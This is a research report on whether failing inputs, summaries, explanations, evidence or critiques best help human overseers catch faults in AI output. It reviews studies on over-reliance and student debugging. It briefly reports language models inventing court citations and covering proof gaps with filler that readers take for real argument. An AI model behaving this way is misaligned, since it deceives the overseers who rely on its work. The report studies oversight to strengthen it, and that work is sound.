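# Do concrete counterexamples help human overseers more than summaries or explanations?

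## What is being compared, and what must an overseer do with it?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight of AI as a loop in which a person monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to act and then intervenes, for instance by correcting one output or halting the system. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be designed so that people can oversee them (European Commission, *Article 14*). Here, an overseer is anyone who must decide whether an AI system's output or behaviour is acceptable, such as a radiologist checking an AI-drafted report or a programmer deciding whether to use code that a language model wrote.

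Overseers seldom have time to redo the work, so their judgments depend heavily on what they are shown. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until they add up to a reason to intervene. This can fail because the right cue never reaches the overseer, or because the overseer overlooks or misreads it. A developer could help by supplying a case on which the system fails, a short description of what the system did, or an explanation of why its answer is right or wrong. Source passages and written objections are other options, and each of the five gives the overseer something different to check.

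### One fault in five forms

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, used a small task that shows the differences well, in an experiment on whether tests help people judge AI-written code. A function receives a string of characters. It must return True if the string consists of exactly two lowercase words with a single underscore between them, and False otherwise. That requirement is the specification, a statement of what a program or system is supposed to do. A faulty version in Python might look like this:

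```python
import re

def lower_underscore(text):
    return bool(re.fullmatch(r"[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+", text))
```

The pattern in quotation marks is a regular expression, a compact notation for describing strings. `[a-z]+` stands for one or more lowercase letters. The part in round brackets stands for an underscore followed by one or more lowercase letters, and the plus sign after the closing bracket allows that part to repeat. The function therefore correctly returns True for "aa_bb" but also wrongly returns True for "aa_bb_cc". Deleting the last plus sign fixes the error.

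| Form | What the overseer sees | What the overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample, or failing input: a specific input on which the system does the wrong thing, with what it does there | "aa_bb_cc" returns True | Run the function on that string and compare the result with the specification |
| Summary: a shorter description of what the system does, with no claim about why it is right | "Checks that a string consists of lowercase words with underscores between them" | Compare the description with the specification and spot that the limit of two words has gone missing |
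| Explanation: an account of why an output came about, or why it is right or wrong | "The plus sign after the bracket lets the second part repeat, so three or more words get through" | Follow the reasoning through the code, given some knowledge of the notation |
| Evidence: source material that the overseer can check directly | The entry for the plus sign in the Python manual | Confirm that the passage is genuine, then work out what it implies for this code |
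| Critique: a written claim that the work has a particular flaw | "The function does not enforce the limit of two words" | Look for an input or a line of code that bears the claim out |

The versions in the table are all accurate, but real ones often aren't. A summary can describe what the programmer intended instead of what the code does. "Checks for two lowercase words with an underscore between them" matches the specification, so an overseer who compared the two would approve the faulty function. An explanation can make a mistake sound right as fluently as it can expose one. For example, "the pattern requires letters, an underscore and more letters, so only two-word strings pass" is wrong only in its last clause. A critique can also be false, but an overseer can disprove a clear one, such as "the function accepts the empty string", by running the code once.

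A single comment can also combine several forms. A reviewer's comment that names the plus sign, quotes the manual and gives "aa_bb_cc" as a test is a critique, an explanation, a piece of evidence and a counterexample. An experiment showing that such comments help does not by itself show which of these forms helped.

A minimal counterexample is a failing case that stops failing if any part of it is removed. For example, "aa_bb_cc" can be shortened to "a_b_c", which fails in the same way. "a_b_c" is minimal because the function gives the right answer if any character is taken out. A systematic flaw is a fault that affects a whole class of inputs. The flaw here affects every string of three or more lowercase words with single underscores between them, and the overseer has seen only one such string.

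### Noticing, locating, repairing and judging reach

An overseer may have four jobs. Noticing means realising that True is the wrong answer for "aa_bb_cc". Locating the fault means finding the plus sign. Repairing it means changing the code so that it rejects the bad strings and still accepts "aa_bb". Judging its reach means working out which other inputs it affects, and so predicting that the code will also get "aa_bb_cc_dd" wrong.

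Software engineering has long had names for most of these tasks. The IEEE glossary, which *Swarm Debugging* (2019) cites, defines debugging as detecting, locating and correcting faults. This definition doesn't include finding a fault's reach, which may matter most to someone overseeing an AI system because it determines whether they should correct one answer or withdraw the system. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar distinction between real-time oversight, in which a person overrides single outputs, and systemic oversight, in which someone watches many cases and has the system retrained or redesigned.

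A programmer can easily fix a counterexample without fixing other inputs that fail for the same reason. For example, they could add a line that returns False whenever a string contains exactly two underscores. The function would then reject "aa_bb_cc" but still accept "aa_bb_cc_dd".

Professionals also write patches that handle the case they were shown without fixing the fault. Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues (2017), in *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?*, asked eleven software engineers and one researcher to debug 27 real errors in two open-source programs, the search tools find and grep. For each error, participants received a short bug report and a test that failed because of it, and had to identify the faulty statements, explain the error and write a patch. Of the patches, 97% passed the failing test, but only 63% passed the researchers' code review. Three in four of the incorrect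 patches either broke something else or fixed the error only partly. For example, find mishandled a plus or minus sign before a number of days, and one incorrect patch handled only the minus sign. Because every participant had a failing test, the study cannot show whether the test helped them or narrowed their focus. It does show that passing the test and fixing the fault are separate measurements, which differed by 34 percentage points even among professionals.

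An aid can also improve one kind of performance while damaging another. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some also saw how many dollars the model added for each bathroom or square foot. When the model used only two features, people who saw this arithmetic were better at guessing what it would predict. But the first two experiments also included an odd apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, that the model priced too high. People who saw the arithmetic stayed closer to that bad estimate than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers suspected information overload, and when they added a note pointing out the unusual apartments,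 the difference nearly disappeared. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for reviewing code or legal advice. The lesson for experimenters still applies, because if the team had measured only how well people understood the model, they would have missed the harm from showing its arithmetic.

Most experiments measure one or two of the four tasks. Fakhoury and colleagues, for example, did not let participants edit the code, so their results cover recognising correct code but not repairing it. Studies of AI advice usually record whether people accept or reject an answer, which tests noticing.

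### Who knows the right answer?

A failing input is useful only to someone who can tell that the output is wrong. In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, illustrate the problem with a function that checks for leap years. It correctly returns false for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. An overseer who remembers only that leap years come every fourth year would report a bug, and would accept a function that returned true.

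Programmers have trouble with this on small tasks too. In one exercise from the study by Fakhoury and colleagues, a function had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. Participants who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 together with the answer 0 all agreed that it was right. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3, which is the obvious gap in the list if one forgets the rule about starting from 0. The groups were tiny, since the whole study had 15 participants.

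The specification may not settle which output is correct. The underscore task comes from a public set of programming problems, and its original wording asked for strings that contain "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". True is a defensible answer for "aa_bb_cc" under that wording. The string became a clear counterexample only when the researchers rewrote the task to say two sequences and a single underscore. There may also be no shared oracle. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes that engineers and users may disagree about the expected result, and for practical purposes leaves the decision to the engineer who wrote the code change.

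Mughal and Bilal describe one way round the problem, differential testing, which runs two programs that should agree and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. An overseer who receives such a disagreement knows that at least one program is wrong but still has to work out which. That can be hard in specialist fields. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) concerns software that applies medical rules to records and returns pass, fail, warning or not applied. The paper's tools can generate inputs that produce each of these results, but for a randomly generated input it is unclear which result the rule should give.

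The value of a counterexample therefore depends heavily on the kind of output. If an addition function returns 7 for 2 and 3, the oracle is trivial. But suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may withhold rent, and gets a page of legal advice that omits one exception. The failing input is her question, so a counterexample shows the overseer only the question and the page, which the overseer already had. Seeing the omission takes legal knowledge. A long medical answer with one wrong dose poses the same problem. In these cases, a critique that points to the relevant sentence, or evidence from the statute or the prescribing guide, has to serve as part of the oracle.

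Some parts of a long answer are still easy to check. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. Anyone with a legal database could have checked each citation in minutes. A brief's argument is harder to check, because it can be sound in four paragraphs and unsound in the fifth.

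### Counterexamples and counterfactual explanations

Research on explaining AI decisions has a similar-sounding term, the counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines it as a statement that the system would have returned a different result if certain variables had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) gives a typical example, in which a rejected loan applicant would have got the loan with a salary of £50,000 instead of £35,000.

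That statement doesn't imply that the rejection was a mistake. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would flip the system's decision, and it can be true of a system that works as it should. A counterexample involves a claim that the output is wrong, and it needs no second input for comparison. Even when the code is faulty, as with the underscore function, a correct counterfactual may not reveal the fault. "Had the string been 'aa_bb_cC', the function would have returned False" is true, but a reader learns from it only that capital letters matter.

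The techniques behind the two still overlap. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, compares counterfactual explanations with adversarial examples, which are inputs constructed to fool a classifier. The same method can produce both. Freiesleben argues that they differ in their relation to the true label and in how strictly the new input must stay close to the original. An adversarial example is a counterexample in the sense used here, because the classifier gets it wrong. A counterfactual can also be a counterexample. If changing only the applicant's sex turned a refusal into an approval, that would expose a fault, but only if the overseer holds that sex should make no difference, so this case also needs an oracle.

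### Measuring over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) uses the term appropriate reliance for the other two outcomes, in which people accept correct predictions or fix wrong ones.

A single accuracy score hides the difference. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and an overseer accepts or rejects each answer. The figures below are invented.

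| Condition | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 60 | 10 | 70% |
| Aid A | 76 | 4 | 80% |
| Aid B | 62 | 18 | 80% |

Both aids raise accuracy by ten points. Aid A does it by making the overseer agree with nearly everything, so over-reliance, the share of wrong answers the overseer accepts, rises from 50% to 80%. Aid B cuts it to 10%. If the purpose of oversight is to catch errors, aid A is worse than no aid, but the accuracy column doesn't show this. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier studies with a similar pattern, in which explanations appeared to raise acceptance of both correct and incorrect predictions. Yet *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments selected for measuring reliance properly, and only 13 reported over-reliance as such, while 16 reported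 the accuracy of the final decision.

Even studies that report over-reliance do not all define it the same way. In most of the 22, people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone who was right at first switches after seeing wrong advice. An older, broader definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, also counts people who were wrong at first and stay wrong when the AI is wrong too. The broader definition suits most overseers better, because someone who receives finished code or a finished report usually has no answer of their own to switch from.

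Percentages need the same care, because their denominators differ. Among cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides the number of harmful switches by the number of cases in which the AI was wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, reports that bad advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases in which they had been right at first. Those cases can include ones in which the AI was also right and could not have misled anyone, so the figure looks reassuringly small. It rose above 10% when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

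All these measures require knowing which outputs were wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this works for code and factual questions but not for long answers that are partly right, where a reader may accept one claim and reject the next. In addition, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used laypeople or crowd workers, often on tasks outside their expertise, so these participants' error rates are a poor guide to how often a radiologist or a senior engineer would accept a wrong answer.

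## Why might one failing input be easier to check than an explanation?

A specification usually makes a claim about every possible input, so a single failing input refutes it. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) splits such a claim into conditions H that an input must meet and a proposition P that must then be true. A counterexample is an input x that meets H but makes P false. For the underscore function, H requires x to be a string, and P requires the function to return what the specification asks for. An overseer who receives "aa_bb_cc" can test the claim by running the function once and judging one result.

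Confirming that a function is correct takes far more checking than showing that it fails on one input. When the function correctly returns True for "aa_bb", the overseer has learned about only one string. An explanation can cover every string, but only if each of its steps holds, and a reader who doesn't know where a mistake might be has to check them all. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Dijkstra (1970) noted that if each of N parts of a program is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of about pᴺ. The same calculation applies to arguments. If a reader is 98% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all 30 hold is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%.

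The Jacobian conjecture, which an AI-generated counterexample refuted in July 2026, shows how wide this gap can be. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns polynomial maps, which use polynomials to move points around in space. It states that if such a map's Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, which means the map never folds or crushes the space around any point, then another polynomial map can undo it. The noted mathematicians Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner each claimed a proof, but both proofs contained subtle errors, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

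The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the company's model Fable 5, fits in one social media post. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, gives the formula and the check. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. Most of the check is school arithmetic. For example, the map's third coordinate is 2z₁ − 3z₁²z₂ − z₁³z₃, and the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that by the time he woke up the next morning, someone had verified the result in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

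Finding the map was much harder than checking it. For a map of this degree, up to 1,329 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, while a single polynomial of that degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao therefore considers a brute-force search very unlikely to succeed. The formula also doesn't show why it works, and mathematicians had to supply a geometric explanation afterwards.

### Exposing a false counterexample

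Buzzard also told Roytburg that language models tend to cover gaps in long proofs with filler that a reader can easily mistake for a real argument. Lean removes much of this problem by checking every step, so the overseer only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. But an explanation of a tenancy dispute or a scan seldom comes in a form that Lean can check.

A counterexample can be false because the input breaks the rules, the system doesn't give the reported output, or the output is right. A short program can often catch an illegal input, and running the system once exposes a misreported output. Many language models give varying answers to the same question, so checking their outputs may take several runs or a log of the original one. Rerunning the system doesn't help if the output is right and the person or tool reporting the failure expected a wrong answer.

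Counterexamples that mistake a correct output for an error can be common. Sinha and colleagues had language models look for errors in programs submitted to Codeforces, a programming competition site. In one version, each model wrote its own slow but simple solution, generated random inputs and looked for one on which the two programs gave different outputs. On average, 35% of all attempts ended in a false counterexample. Of these false counterexamples, 14% used illegal inputs and 86% arose because the model's own solution was wrong. In the latter cases, an overseer who ran the submitted program would have seen exactly the output that the model reported, and would have had to realise that it was correct.

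When the claim is mathematical, a machine can also check that a counterexample works. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes models that propose a counterexample and then write a Lean proof that it works, which Lean rejects if the counterexample is wrong.

People may skip a check that takes too much effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that over-reliance is partly a strategic choice: people weigh the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it. In some earlier experiments, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so the explanation gave people little reason to check. By this argument, a failing input should reduce over-reliance when running and judging it takes less effort than redoing the work. An explanation that is equally quick to verify should also reduce it.

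### Two ways to miss a fault

A failing input helps only if someone finds one and the overseer then recognises the output as wrong. Write f for the chance that a search finds a failing input in a faulty system, and r for the chance that the overseer recognises the failure when shown it. Then:

chance of catching the fault = f × r

The failing input helps more than an explanation whenever f × r is larger than e, the chance that the overseer would catch the same fault by reading the explanation. The next two examples use invented numbers.

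Suppose an AI-written function should sort a list of numbers but also drops duplicates. Given 3, 1, 3, it returns 1, 3. A search would probably find such a list (f = 0.9), and nearly anyone would see that a 3 is missing (r = 0.95), so the overseer would catch the fault about 86% of the time. An accurate explanation would mention that the code turns the list into a set before sorting it. If 40% of readers remember that a set keeps only one copy of each number, the explanation would reveal the fault less than half as often as the failing input.

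Suppose a program calculates drug doses but fails to reduce them for patients with poor kidney function. For one patient, it returns 340 mg instead of 255 mg. A search has a 90% chance of finding a case like this (f = 0.9), but 340 mg looks like an ordinary dose, so the overseer has only a 20% chance of recognizing it as wrong (r = 0.2). Overall, the overseer catches the fault 18% of the time. An explanation that the program multiplies body weight by a standard dose per kilogram might lead 60% of pharmacists to ask about kidney function. In this case, the explanation is more useful than the failing input, provided that it describes what the program really does.

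Published values of f vary widely. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested language models on faulty contest programs that had passed a weaker set of tests. The best model found a failing input for 65% of them, but only 24% with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. The best model that Sinha and colleagues tested in early 2025 found one for less than 10%, although on a different set of programs. Both teams had correct reference solutions to compare against. Overseers of legal or medical advice seldom do, so f is likely to be lower there.

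Even in programming, judging an output can itself be a hard problem. Shi and colleagues give the example of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. In fewer than 5% of cases, human experts had to write or repair the software that checked inputs and outputs.

### How often does it fail?

One failure proves that the failure rate is above zero. If there are N possible inputs and a deliberate search finds one that fails, the failure rate could be anywhere from 1/N to 100%. Sinha and colleagues came across 21 contest programs with code planted to give a wrong answer only when one unlikely number appeared in the input, perhaps as bait for rivals. A failing input for one of these programs looks the same as a failing input for a program that is nearly always wrong.

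Passed tests have the opposite weakness, because they usually can't rule out a bug. Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible pairs would have taken more than 10,000 years on the machine he described. A tester can only sample, and may miss whole classes of critical cases. He concluded that tests can reveal bugs but can never prove a program free of them. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes an exception when there are few enough inputs to try them all.

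Random sampling does allow a weaker conclusion. Suppose a system fails on a share p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs at random. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 random trials without a failure, the tester can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

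The bound assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester recognises only a share r of them, the bound becomes 3/(r × n), so with r = 0.5 the 300 clean trials give a bound of only 2%. The trials must also be independent and come from the same mix of inputs that the system will receive in use, so 300 textbook questions give no bound for questions from worried tenants.

The 3/n rule doesn't apply to inputs that someone found by deliberate search, because those inputs aren't sampled from ordinary use. A search aimed at weak spots may be far more informative than random trials, or all 300 attempts may be in the wrong place, and the formula gives the same result either way.

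A failure count can be meaningless if an interested party selects which results to show. If a system fails 1% of the time, a batch of 300 random trials has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of showing no failures. A developer who runs twenty batches has a 63% chance of getting at least one such batch to show the overseer. A critic can mislead in the other direction by reporting only the worst failures. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses will produce about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and a report of the worst ten would look damning. In both cases the overseer needs to know how many inputs the person tried, how they chose them and how many failed.

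An overseer can also become too confident in a program when a search finds no failing input. Sinha and colleagues ran random test generators for a minute each on 403 programs that they knew to be wrong, and the tests exposed only 58, or 14%. Suppose an overseer initially thinks a program is as likely to be wrong as right. If a search that exposes 14% of wrong programs finds nothing, the chance that the program is wrong is still 0.86/(0.86 + 1), or 46%. If the search exposed 65% of wrong programs, that chance would drop to 26%. The team had picked programs with subtle mistakes, so random tests would do better on ordinary wrong programs. But the four established test collections that Shi and colleagues examined also missed between 14% and 25% of wrong contest programs. Adding inputs aimed at particular programs' weaknesses cut this to about 4%.

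### Flaws that no single input shows

Some faulty work passes every test because the fault isn't in any one output. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes, most of which had passed an automated test suite. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of human-written changes that the projects had accepted. Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and a better test might have exposed these. Others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. No failing input can reveal faults of this second kind, so the reviewer needs a critique that identifies the lines and the convention they break. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to revise their work, so the rejection rate may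 not hold for current systems.

A program can follow its specification perfectly and still do harm if the specification is wrong. Suppose a shop's rule is to refund any order returned within 30 days, and nobody thought of gift cards that the customer has already spent. Refunding a spent card passes the test because the rule requires it. To catch the mistake, the shop's owner needs a plain summary of the rule or examples of its results. The test can also be wrong, so that a correct program fails it. OpenAI warns that tests in coding benchmarks can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution.

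Statistical bias has to be shown with counts across many cases. For example, a lending model might approve 60% of applicants from one group and 45% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each refusal might be defensible by itself, and changing an applicant's group on the form might not change any decision if the model relies on postcodes that differ between the groups. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the 15-point gap is about seven times its standard error, but with ten in each group it could easily be chance. A useful report would give the approval rates, the number of applicants in each group and how the investigators decided who was equally qualified.

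### What experiments should find

If this reasoning is right, it should show up in how people perform:

1. Failing inputs should help most when people can easily judge the output. The benefit should shrink as judging gets harder, even if the search finds just as many failures.
2. Explanations should reduce over-reliance when they make checking cheaper. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict a larger benefit over showing the AI's answer alone as tasks get harder, and less over-reliance as explanations get easier to follow.
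3. A failing input should help people notice a fault more than it helps them judge its reach, since the logic guarantees only that one case is wrong. Whether people generalise from it anyway is a question for psychology.
4. People who hear that a search found nothing should accept more faulty work than people who hear of no search, unless they also learn how often such searches miss.
5. For poor structure, wrong specifications and bias, failing inputs should do little, and critiques, summaries or counts should do better.

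The first prediction is the most important to test. If people shown an obviously wrong output still approve the work as often as people who read an explanation, the logical advantage of a counterexample makes no practical difference to oversight.

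## Do failing inputs help people repair faults more than messages, hints or descriptions do?

Most of the direct comparisons come from computing courses, because students produce a lot of faulty work and a computer can mark their repairs. In these trials, failing inputs usually worked better than a bare "incorrect", but only about as well as written hints, or worse. In the one trial that tested it separately, pointing to the exact location of the error worked much better than failing inputs.

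### Location, counterexample or description

That trial is also the closest direct test of the question outside AI. In *Assessing the impact of hints in learning formal specification*, Cunha, Macedo and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 computing undergraduates in Portugal who had never used Alloy, a language for writing specifications in logic. The students drew codes that randomly assigned them to four groups. They studied a one-page guide for about ten minutes, then had five minutes to try to repair each of 12 specifications. Each specification contained one error.

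In the first task, the specification should have required that every photo have exactly one user who posted it. The faulty version was:

```
all p:Photo | lone posts.p
```

In Alloy, `lone` means "at most one", so this version also allows photos that nobody posted. Replacing `lone` with `one` fixes it.

The control group learned only that the specification was wrong. The location group saw the faulty piece highlighted, with a sentence telling them to change it. The counterexample group saw a diagram of a small situation that the specification handled wrongly, and a note on whether the correct version should allow or forbid it. For the first task, a photo with no poster would be one such situation. The researchers chose these diagrams by hand and kept them minimal. The description group read a sentence stating what the faulty version actually required, which this report counts as a summary.

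A week later, all the students wrote 12 new specifications from scratch, without help. The table gives group averages.

| Help in the first session | Students | Specifications repaired (of 12) | Correct repairs per attempt | Correct specifications a week later (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 5.67 | 0.15 | 5.95 |
| Location | 25 | 9.12 | 0.28 | 4.84 |
| Counterexample | 19 | 5.42 | 0.15 | 5.89 |
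| Description | 20 | 4.75 | 0.11 | 4.95 |

The location group repaired significantly more specifications than each of the other three groups (p < 0.01 in each comparison), which did not differ significantly from one another. A week later, the four groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.68).

With about 20 students per group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. The published standard errors give a 95% interval for the counterexample's effect of about 1.9 fewer repairs to 1.4 more. This excludes a benefit as large as the location group's 3.5 extra repairs, but not a benefit of about one repair.

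A technical fault also stopped the counterexample on the screen from updating correctly in three of the 12 tasks, all in the second half of the session. The conclusions were the same when the researchers analysed only the first half. Despite the fault, the counterexample group did slightly better in the second half, and only a couple of students reported the problem. Cunha and colleagues suspect that many had stopped looking at the diagrams by then. If so, the result depends as much on whether beginners will use a counterexample as on how much they can learn from one. One student in the group wrote that the diagrams became clearer with practice.

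The design favoured the location hint in some ways. In the first task, the highlighted word had only three possible replacements (`no`, `some` and `one`), so a student who didn't understand the fault would still find the right one in two tries on average. Cunha and colleagues doubt that students guessed, because the location group made fewer attempts per repair, but guessing among three options also takes few attempts. Guessing would have worked less well in the quarter of tasks where a whole expression was wrong.

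The counterexamples also stayed the same throughout each task. A student who edited the specification and failed again learned only that it was still wrong, whereas the teaching platform normally produces a new counterexample after each failed attempt. An incorrect repair can still rule out the one counterexample shown. For example, changing `lone` to `some`, which means "at least one", would rule out the photo with no poster but allow photos with two, a mistake that a second counterexample would have exposed.

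### Counterexamples against a bare verdict

*How Can Automatic Feedback Help Students Construct Automata?* (D'Antoni, Kini and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 377 students at two American universities. The students had to draw finite automata, which are diagrams of states and arrows that read a string one symbol at a time and then accept or reject it. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three kinds of feedback: a verdict of right or wrong, a verdict with a string that the drawing misclassified, or a verdict with a written hint. Students in the second group got a new counterexample after every failed attempt.

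In one problem, students had to build an automaton that accepts a string only if "ba" appears in it exactly twice. A common mistake was to accept strings in which "ba" appears at least twice. The counterexample was "bababa", where "ba" appears three times. The hint was that the student's automaton accepted strings with "ba" at least twice.

| Measure | Verdict only | Counterexample | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
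| Attempts per homework problem | 3.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Time from first attempt to correct solution | 394 seconds | 245 seconds | 264 seconds |
| Gain in grade after first feedback (points out of 10) | 2.28 | 2.56 | 2.49 |
| Grade on a final problem with one attempt (out of 10) | 9.67 | 9.71 | 9.67 |
| Optional practice problems abandoned | 44% | 27% | 33% |

The number of attempts and grade gains did not differ significantly by type of feedback. Students who received only a verdict took significantly longer than either of the other two groups, whose times did not differ significantly from each other. The verdict-only group also abandoned significantly more practice problems.

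The grades were too high to show much difference. The homework average was 9.78 out of 10, and nearly everyone got full marks on the one-attempt problem, which D'Antoni and colleagues concede was probably too easy. A harder final problem might have shown whether either kind of feedback taught students more. The attempt counts are also hard to interpret, because a student given only a verdict may think longer before trying again.

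Students' opinions slightly favoured counterexamples. In a survey of 122 students, those who had received counterexamples found their feedback less confusing and more helpful for understanding mistakes (p = 0.04) than those who had received hints did. Twelve other students from the hint group compared the two directly, and five preferred counterexamples, five preferred hints and two were undecided.

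We can't tell from the near tie how counterexamples compare with any single alternative, because the hints were of several kinds. Some summarised what the student's automaton accepted, some described the whole class of strings it got wrong, and some pointed to a part of the automaton, such as the arrows leaving a particular state. When the software couldn't produce a description in time, the hint could be a counterexample.

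Some of the hints were also hard to read. For a problem in which strings starting with "a" must not end with "b", some students got the hint that their automaton accepted strings in which "every symbol after the last occurrence of a is an a". This means that the string ends in "a" or has no "a" in it. Three of the 11 students who read this hint gave up, compared with one of the 11 who saw the misclassified string "bab". On the "ba" problem, where the hint was clear, one of the 24 students who read it gave up, compared with two of the 22 who saw the counterexample. These numbers are very small, and the researchers picked the two cases as illustrations. When a course in Iceland later adopted the tool, the team had it show a counterexample whenever a hint would have been too complicated.

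Grades left more room for improvement in a study by Hao, Wilson and colleagues (2019), *Investigating the Essential of Meaningful Automated Formative Feedback for Programming Assignments*. In it, 46 students completed three programming assignments of 200 to 300 lines each. One lab group saw which tests had failed and what each one tested. Another also saw the input, the expected output and the actual output. The first group averaged 70, 64 and 80 out of 100 on the three assignments, and the second averaged 95, 86 and 84. A third group, which also got hints, did not differ significantly from the second. Although the students were split at random, everyone in a lab session got the same kind of feedback, so a good teaching assistant or a few talkative students in one session could account for part of the gap.

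The evidence for showing a failing input and nothing more comes from *Effective Feedback for Introductory CS Theory* (Bezáková, Fluet and colleagues, 2020), which compared two sections of the same course on five homework questions about automata, grammars and similar models. The 29 students in one section submitted their answers through a tool that responded to each wrong attempt with a string that their answer misclassified. The 35 students in the other section handed in their homework in the traditional way. The section with the tool averaged higher on all five questions, significantly so on three. It averaged lower on the shared final exam, 70% against 80%, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain its higher homework scores.

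Resubmission could also explain the gain. Only students with the tool could keep trying until they were right, and they submitted nine times per question on average. A tool that only replied "incorrect" might have produced much of the same gain, since D'Antoni's verdict-only students also ended up with nearly perfect homework. Bezáková and colleagues argue that a witness is the right amount of feedback because it proves an answer wrong without giving away the repair. Their study could not test this, as it had no group with hints or bare verdicts. They saw no carry-over to related exam questions, but they hadn't expected any because the tool covered less than a tenth of the homework.

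Evidence from database courses is weaker still. *Explaining Wrong Queries Using Small Examples* (2019) describes a tool that shows students a tiny database on which their query returns the wrong result. In a class of about 170, students chose whether to use it. On the hardest problem the tool covered, the 120 users averaged 94.4 out of 100 and the 49 non-users 89.8. The paper argues that diligence alone can't explain this lead, because users did no better than non-users on a dissimilar problem the tool didn't cover. But scores varied so much that the 4.6-point gap is only about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

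### A failing run against a compiler message

Compilers often report a possible error and its location, not just that a program failed. The programming language OCaml, for example, rejects programs that mix incompatible types of data. Suppose a function that computes factorials returns `true` instead of 1 at its last step. The compiler reports that an expression has type `bool` but should have type `int`, which is accurate but means little to a beginner.

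*Dynamic Witnesses for Static Type Errors (or, Ill-Typed Programs Usually Go Wrong)* (Seidel, Jhala and Weimer, 2016) describes a tool that takes a program with a type error, finds an input that makes it fail, and displays the run as a trace, a record of the function calls and the values they return. For a faulty factorial function, the trace follows the calls until the program has to multiply 1 by `true`.

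The researchers tested the traces in an exam with 60 students. Each student had four short faulty programs to explain and fix, two with a trace and two with the compiler's message. The aid for each program was assigned at random. Markers judged answers correct 10% to 30% more often when students had the trace. But only two of the eight comparisons (an explanation and a fix for each program) were statistically significant, both for the same program.

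One reason is that the samples were small, with between 13 and 28 answers per program and aid, because some students ran out of time or skipped questions. All eight differences pointed the same way, which makes luck less likely, but the same students supplied both the explanations and the fixes, so the differences are not fully independent. The researchers also excluded blank answers. For one program, only 13 of a possible 30 students with the trace answered. If the trace discouraged weaker students from answering, the remaining answers would make it look more helpful than it was.

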